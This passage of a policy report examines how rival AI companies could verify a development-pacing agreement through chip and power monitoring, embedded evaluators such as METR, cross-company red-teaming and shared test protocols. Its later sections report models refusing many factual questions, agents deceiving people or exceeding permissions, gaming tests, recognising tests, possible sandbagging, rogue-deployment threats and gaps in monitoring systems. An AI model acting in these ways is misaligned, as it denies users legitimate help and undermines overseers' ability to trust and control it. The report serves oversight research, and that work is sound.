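| Partial re-running | 1–5 years | A data centre that everyone trusts |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware beside each chip | 2–5 years | Mass production; hidden back doors |
| Separate devices in the network or power supply | Perhaps months (Harack and colleagues) | Little testing against cheats |
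| Full verification of rules for data centres | Within 5 years (Harack and colleagues) | Political will |

The sources disagree most about separate devices. Harack and colleagues thought focused work might produce and install them within months, while Baker and colleagues expected that companies or states could get around them until research had advanced substantially. Both could be right, since building a device takes much less time than becoming confident that nobody can fool it. Kimpson's experiment supports the more cautious view, because the monitor worked very well until someone tampered with its baseline.

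Partial re-running may also take until after 2029, the latest date suggested by the 2024 estimates, because those estimates count years of serious work and the experiments published in 2026 are still small. Kimpson measured one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre.

### Companies under one government and rival states

Companies that answer to the same government can use simpler verification methods. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who may read the code running on a chip doesn't need to infer from its power use whether it is training a model. Courts can order a company to produce its records, governments can punish false statements, and staff can report violations. An American company would struggle to build a secret site with 29,000 chips because its suppliers, lenders and employees could all reveal it.

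The more realistic danger is that a company hides a run on chips it is known to have. The companies could reduce much of this danger now with a chip inventory that suppliers confirm, commitments before each large run, and inspectors who can read the code and the logs of which job used which chips. They could add power meters as an independent check. Inspectors who found a discrepancy could ask for an explanation and then for the transcript. These measures would probably catch a large run that many employees knew about, but would probably miss one by a few researchers who disguised their work as something else.

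Rival states can't rely on any common court. A government could order its companies to lie, forge the sales records, silence witnesses or plant a back door in the monitoring hardware. It might also refuse to let foreigners inspect chips its military uses. An agreement between such states would need most of the methods that are still years away, including tamper-proof hardware and a neutral data centre. Scher and Thiergart think governments would have to treat AI chips almost as seriously as nuclear materials. An agreement that covered American companies and Chinese developers would need this stronger checking, even if only companies signed it.

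Baker and colleagues suggest that companies pilot the unfinished methods through voluntary commitments. A pacing agreement could require each signatory to host a trial of power meters or partial re-running at one data centre, and to let outside experts try to cheat the system. Checking compliance would depend at first on the simpler methods, and the trials would show how much to trust the ones being tested.

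## Giving outside evaluators access inside the companies

Chip counts and power meters can show that a company trained a model, but not which earlier model was used in the research or whether staff ignored a waiting period. Finding that out requires reading the logs and questioning the people involved, which evaluators embedded in the company would do. In his September plan, Amodei wanted them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

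### What an evaluator has to see, ask and publish

Suppose a company has promised to keep its training runs under a computing cap and to wait 60 days before it uses a new model for capability research. To confirm that it did, an evaluator would need:

- Training plans that the company files before each run starts, so that evaluators can confirm a delay.
- Logs of which people and automated jobs used which model, and of where the output went. These are the main evidence for a waiting period.
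- A list of every model and checkpoint in internal use, including unreleased ones.
- Incident reports, including those the company considers minor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.
- Private interviews with staff, who know about plans and shortcuts that never reach a log.
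- The right to publish a conclusion without the company's consent. Otherwise rivals might hear from the evaluator only when the news is good.

Evaluators also need enough time to notice what is missing. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

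### The terms Anthropic gave METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

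METR has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can dispute the redactions publicly. Evaluators at the highest level have similar publication rights to those at the middle level, and nearly the same access as employees.

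SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face.

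The lowest level is of little use for a pacing agreement, because if Anthropic refused to approve an unfavourable review, its rivals might never learn that the review existed.

### How the terms compare with what each side wanted

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted, and METR proposed its own terms on 14 October.

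| Term | What companies sought, discussed or already used | METR's proposal, 14 October | Anthropic's terms for METR, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Strict editorial control | Timely publication | No veto over findings |
| Redactions | Some existing contracts bar firms from publishing confidential information without consent | Openness about redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them in public |
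| Talking to staff | Company employees observe evaluators at work | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Limits on access | Not reported | Openness about limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Work at rival companies | Nobody works inside two companies at once | Not reported | Not reported |

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, and it reserves approval rights only for new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier pilot, in July and August, in which METR and Redwood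 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Anthropic's final terms are much better than the ones it reportedly wanted ten days earlier. The biggest remaining gap is that staff are encouraged to talk to evaluators, but evaluators have no right to interview them alone. The reported terms also set no deadline for publication, so a long argument over redactions could delay a finding until it is useless. If a waiting period lasts 60 days, rivals need to hear about a breach within weeks.

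AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asks for several other protections. Companies would have to limit the time they spend on redactions and let evaluators speak directly to the board. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

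### What METR has published from inside

METR's access has grown over several years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as pilots of "informal" evaluation procedures. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

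METR's list of publications includes three more reports from inside the two companies since 15 October. On 20 October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Two days later it published the results of the OpenAI pilot, for which METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

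The 5 November report on how fast Anthropic was speeding up is more relevant to pacing. METR saw data on computing power, training efficiency and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Zvi, Anthropic could redact anything it wanted. METR could say only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

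This is hard to reconcile with the narrowly defined redactions announced three weeks earlier. METR had been working on the investigation for months, so older terms may have applied. If the October terms did apply, the permitted categories must be far broader than the press accounts suggest. UA.News lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and figures on training efficiency don't obviously fit any of them.

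Still, METR could publish its main conclusion. Competitors in a pacing agreement would then know what an evaluator with access to the redacted evidence had concluded, but they couldn't check the reasoning.

### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have done

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
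|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment isn't settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
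| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Such a disclosure could still be useful, since readers would notice that OpenAI had refused to confirm something about its own conduct.

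These agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Zvi notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and can speak to only some employees. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so none could confirm that it had kept a pacing commitment. The projects may still be a reasonable start. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

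Google, Meta and xAI have taken fewer visible steps. Along with OpenAI and Anthropic, they signed the White House accord, which recommends independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites posts by Musk and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the industry's calls for embedded evaluators. But METR's list, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from inside any of the three companies since September. Earlier in the year, Google and Meta had taken part in METR's joint assessment of four companies.

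### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Evaluators and examiners have similar access to the building, but examiners have much more power. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. They can demand records, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, and lying to them can be a crime. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to do anything.

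Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but their agency can act on a finding without telling the public. An evaluator with no legal powers, such as METR, can affect a company only by informing others, such as the board, rivals, customers or the government. Each redaction therefore reduces METR's influence more than the same secrecy would reduce a bank supervisor's.

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. METR's *Featured Research* says that it takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Banks, by contrast, pay fees to some of their supervisors but can't withhold them after a bad report. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could survive financially if a company turned against it, but it couldn't do this work without access. Rumman Chowdhury,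 who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood openly acknowledged this pressure in their work on the Hugging Face attack. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but that some of their judgment calls had taken into account the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Bank examiners don't have to worry about being invited back. Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees, could start with changes and judgment calls like these, though they don't prove that it has.

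The other evaluators raise more ordinary conflicts of interest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further and rules out any other significant business with AI companies. Faculty would probably fail that test, because its owner Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but it would still be awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

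A pacing agreement can settle who chooses and pays the evaluators without waiting for a law. The signatories could contribute to a fund, and an outside body would use it to pay the evaluators it assigned to each company. The body could also move evaluators between companies every year or two, as bank supervisors do. That conflicts with the companies' wish to stop evaluators from working at more than one of them, but a gap of a few months between postings might be an acceptable compromise.

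### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He welcomed Anthropic's decision, but pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Evaluators with the same access as employees also have as many documents to read. A team of six would spend most of its time keeping up, and Krell expects it would leave some important things unreviewed.

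He is right about vouching for a whole company, but confirming a pacing commitment is a much smaller task. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific claims, and a claim such as "nobody used the new model for capability research before day 60" can be tested by sampling. Suppose staff and agents ran 2,000 research jobs during the waiting period and 2% of them broke the rule. An evaluator who examines 150 jobs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At half an hour per job, this would take six people less than two days.

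Sampling works only if the log includes every job, so evaluators would need to compare the log with the computing records. Sampling also works badly for rare violations, because if a single job broke the rule, the same sample would probably miss it.

Small teams, including the single METR employee at Anthropic and the pair at OpenAI, have found real problems. But Krell's objection applies when a small team finds nothing, because there may be a problem somewhere the team had no time to look. Competitors should take a reported breach seriously whatever the size of the team. Before relying on a report that found no breach, they should ask how much the team examined.

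More money alone won't produce larger evaluation teams. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers. Placing six evaluators at each of five signatories would require thirty people, and many of those qualified work at the companies they would have to assess. This shortage is a good reason to start by checking the few claims that matter most to rivals.

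### Employees as a second source of evidence

Company staff can tell evaluators where to look, which partly makes up for the evaluators' small numbers. But staff will do so only if they believe it is safe, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October has made that harder to believe.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the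 company's intellectual property. The third researcher fired, Jasmine Wang, warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

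Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three researchers did. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. The uncertainty is a problem for anyone drafting a pacing agreement, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Its remaining staff now know they can lose their jobs for dealing with such an organisation, but they don't know what is allowed, so a cautious employee will tell an evaluator as little as possible.

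The law gives only limited protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities, or to someone inside the company who can deal with it. It doesn't clearly cover an employee who tells a private evaluator that the company used a model on day 20 of a 60-day waiting period. Using the model early would break a contract between companies, but not necessarily any law.

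The agreement therefore has to provide the protection itself. Each signatory should state in writing what staff may tell evaluators, and waive its confidentiality clauses for good-faith reports of a suspected breach. Employees should be able to enforce this promise in court, since the company has no reason to enforce it against itself. They also need a reporting channel that bypasses their managers and ideally leads directly to the evaluators.

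Evaluators also have confidentiality obligations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells its staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information. This is sensible, because no company would admit evaluators who leaked its information. But if an employee reports a breach of the pacing agreement to an evaluator whose contract prevents publication, neither of them can tell the other signatories.

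### A minimum access clause

Rivals mainly need to know whether a company kept its promise, and they can find this out without learning how it trains its models. The clause below therefore separates the verdict from the evidence. Its time limits are only suggestions.

1. An outside body assigns at least two evaluator organisations to each signatory and pays them from a common fund. A signatory may object only to a conflict of interest.
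2. Evaluators may see training plans before a run starts, logs of who used which model, a list of all models in internal use, and every incident report. The signatory gives a written reason for each refusal, and evaluators may publish the number of refusals.
3. Evaluators may interview any employee alone. The signatory may not ask what they discussed or punish anyone for a good-faith report.
4. Every month, evaluators state whether the signatory kept each commitment, broke it, or gave them too little evidence to decide. The signatory may not edit or delay this statement.
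5. Evaluators publish their reasons within 30 days. The signatory may redact only categories listed in the agreement, and a neutral arbitrator who has read the full text settles disputes.
6. The signatory may not end or reduce access because of a finding.

When a verdict is published without the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator, so two organisations should examine the same records and publish any disagreement. The companies will probably resist the fourth item most, because it prevents them from softening bad news. It also reveals the fewest secrets, so a company that rejects it can't easily cite the need to protect its technology.

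Even a company that accepts such a clause may give evaluators only nominal access. Other signatories should be concerned if:

- evaluators learn about an incident from the press;
- a manager or lawyer sits in on interviews;
- complete records arrive only after evaluators complain;
- access begins after a training run has finished, or excludes models used only internally;
- the agreed scope covers the behaviour of models but not the company's own promises;
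- evaluators report too little evidence to decide for two months in a row;
- employees who worked closely with evaluators lose their jobs without a written explanation.

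## Running shared red-teaming and common tests

Evaluators who can read a company's logs can tell whether it kept a waiting period. If the agreement sets a capability threshold or a safety standard, someone also has to test the models. Companies already red-team their own models, but rivals have little reason to trust tests that the developer chose, ran and scored itself. The table compares three ways to get results that rivals could trust.

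| Who tests | What the tests can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test each other's models | Whether a model has faults that its developer missed | Rivals are reluctant to show each other unreleased models |
| One outside body tests every company's models | Whether each company has crossed the same threshold | The body sees only what the companies show it |
| Government institutes test models before release | Whether a model is safe to release, including against threats that only governments fully understand | The company may already be using the model internally |

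### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company used the other's API, the interface through which outside developers send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

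Anthropic's main tool was a version of Claude that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually with the model's identity withheld. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic expected. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with users too easily.

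OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

Neither company claimed that these results gave an exact comparison. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. In a simulated sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the test software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Some of OpenAI's tests were biased in Claude's favour because red-teamers had developed the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models.

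The timing is a bigger problem for a pacing agreement. The exercise could reveal faults, but not in time to delay the release of a dangerous model, because it tested only models that were already publicly available. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The two companies later discussed a legally binding contract to test each other's models. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* reports that each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the contract would have excluded unreleased models, so it would have had the same timing problem.

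Press accounts disagree about what happened to the contract. On 22 September 2026, Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cited a second-hand summary saying that the companies had abandoned the contract for unknown reasons. The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, placed the deal in "the recent past", so the talks had probably ended before it was published.

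A rival has a good reason to look hard for faults, but it may also misuse its access. Ehsan points out that a tester could use the answers for distillation, or training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools the same month the two companies published their joint results, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

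Legal liability could also deter companies from shared testing. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar proposal, said that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. This would make a warning hard to ignore, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to oppose letting rivals test its models. Two companies that regularly test each other's models might also be too lenient, since each depends on the other's verdict.

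### One outside body for every company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best example of one body assessing several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a joint report in May. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose.

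METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence, which included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately.

Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

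METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected larger and more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

This design suits a pacing agreement better than the 2025 exercise did, because METR assessed companies at a set time, whether or not they were about to release a model. Its assessment therefore covered the internal models that could contribute to recursive self-improvement. METR also gave little weight to invented scenarios, which made up most of Anthropic's tests in 2025, and relied more on what agents had done in real work.

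But the terms gave the companies too much leeway for the results to be used for enforcement. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, even if its results were alarming, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A pacing agreement would need to attribute results to each company by name and treat withdrawal as a breach.

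The startup Gray Swan publishes test results that name the models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often models exploited gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is Google's lighter line of models, so its result doesn't show how Google's best model behaves. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions, but it has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

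### Government tests before release

Government institutes can test for some dangers that companies and nonprofits can't fully assess, such as a model helping someone build nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The institutes also have no competing model to sell. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute could help standardise test software.

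Such tests are still voluntary in the US, but two proposals in Congress would make them compulsory. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A Senate bill that was still being prepared in September would let the commerce secretary test new models before release. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), any such proposal has a slim chance of passing by the end of the year, so an agreement shouldn't depend on one.

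Two voluntary commitments also mention outside testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to allow some independent testing under the "Paris call", which Google and Meta haven't signed. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies behind the White House accord, including Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But if each company hires its own auditor and each auditor chooses its own tests, rivals still can't compare the results.

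Testing before release can come too late if staff are already using the model widely, as at OpenAI. A pacing agreement should require companies to run the main tests before they start using a model in their own research, regardless of who they later decide to give access to.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on together

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He gave no details, according to InfoCom. OpenAI said the same day that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model was FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

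Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

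The reported collaboration therefore covers how companies should test their models, but not how fast they may develop them. The accounts mention no commitment by the three companies to test each other's models or to delay a model that fails. The body's enforcement powers are also unknown. Companies could still use it to agree on a common test protocol for a pacing agreement.

### A shared test protocol

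The signatories should settle eight points before anyone runs a test:

1. **Model version.** Each company submits its most capable model, released or not, and registers a hash of the weights. Evaluators can then confirm that staff are using the same version.
2. **Safeguards.** Testers run the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and with them to measure what a user could get from it. A capability threshold should use the first result and a safety standard the second.
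3. **Computing effort.** The protocol fixes how much computing power each attempt may use and whether the model may reason at length. More reasoning doesn't always improve behaviour. In OpenAI's scheming tests, Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on.
4. **Tools.** Every model gets the same tools and software. Testers then repeat the test with the developer's own best set-up.
5. **Attempts.** The protocol fixes the number of attempts, and all of them count.
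6. **Scoring.** An outside body scores the results without knowing whose model it is, and people check a sample of the automated scores. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude drew level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader.
7. **Disclosure.** All signatories learn the set-up and whether the model passed, within the limits that competition law sets. Only the developer learns how to reproduce a dangerous result.
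8. **Trigger.** The protocol names the result that starts a duty, and also says what happens if the result is unclear.

If the signatories leave any of these open, a company can choose the version that suits it after seeing the results. The choice of tools alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores on the same day for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

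If an agreement had set a threshold of 80%, OpenAI could have cited the first score and its rivals the second. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is the right one for comparing companies. A danger threshold should use the higher score, because the developer can use its own best software in its research.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, and considered none of them robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves out those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond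 the model's time horizon under the first rule, but within it under the other two.

The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Counting it as failure better shows whether the model can do the work. But a model that cheats by breaking into the scoring system has shown a dangerous ability, so testers should report cheating separately, and it should trigger its own duty under the agreement.

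### How many attempts are enough

Ten attempts at a dangerous task can be too few to show which of two models is more capable. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 11–60% and 31–83%, so the first could be the more capable one. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 attempts each, the intervals shrink to 22–40% and 50–69% and no longer overlap.

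| Successes | 95% interval | Is the true rate below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Unclear |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Unclear |
| 30 of 100 | 22–40% | Very probably |
| 60 of 100 | 50–69% | Very probably not |

The agreement must specify who bears this uncertainty. Suppose a duty applies unless the whole interval is below 50%. A company whose model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would then have to comply, but one whose model succeeded in 30 of 100 would not. This gives companies a reason to pay for thorough testing. But they would have to choose the number of attempts beforehand. Otherwise, they could keep adding attempts and stop when the result looked good.

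On some dangerous tasks, one success is enough to do harm. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in a hundred. A threshold for such tasks should therefore be based on the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as a determined attacker could make.

Using many tests makes it more likely that a safe model will fail one by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A failure could therefore lead to an immediate but temporary hold, with the full duty applying only if the model also fails a second round with new tasks.

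Sometimes testers can't get a usable result, for example because a model solves nearly every task or cheats too often. The hold should apply then too, since the company would otherwise benefit from a test that didn't work. But the hold shouldn't last indefinitely because of someone else's faulty test, so the outside body would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to provide a better one.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

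A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI saw Claude Opus 4 identify in its written reasoning the kind of attack a tester was attempting, while Sonnet 4 flagged a possible role-play or trick. A model that can recognise an attack can plausibly recognise a test too, though the two aren't quite the same.

The obvious remedy is to make tests resemble real work, for example by basing them on tasks from the company's own logs. METR's assessment offers some support for this, since much of its evidence of deception came from agents doing real tasks. But nobody can safely test in real use whether a model would help with an attack, so some of the most important tests will always be artificial. Testers can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and report its behavior in those runs separately.

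Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a model that hides an ability looks just like one that lacks it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks METR used on GPT-5 before its release. In the first, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. This review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. In the second, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

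This is encouraging, but it concerns one model from 2025, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take a lot of work. Reviewing the reasoning works only if models have to write down their real reasoning to do hard tasks. This still seemed true in early 2026. According to METR, the most capable model at each of the four companies couldn't work through long chains of reasoning without writing them out. The companies also said they hadn't intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Signatories should renew that statement and answer a checklist like METR's before each round of tests, and a false answer should count as a breach.

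A company can also train a model on a test it knows about, or on very similar tasks, which raises the model's score more than it improves the model's general ability or safety. Bowman and colleagues favour publishing test materials so that many developers and outside evaluators can use them. Open tests are good for research, but if failing a test would place a duty on a company, the company shouldn't know the questions in advance.

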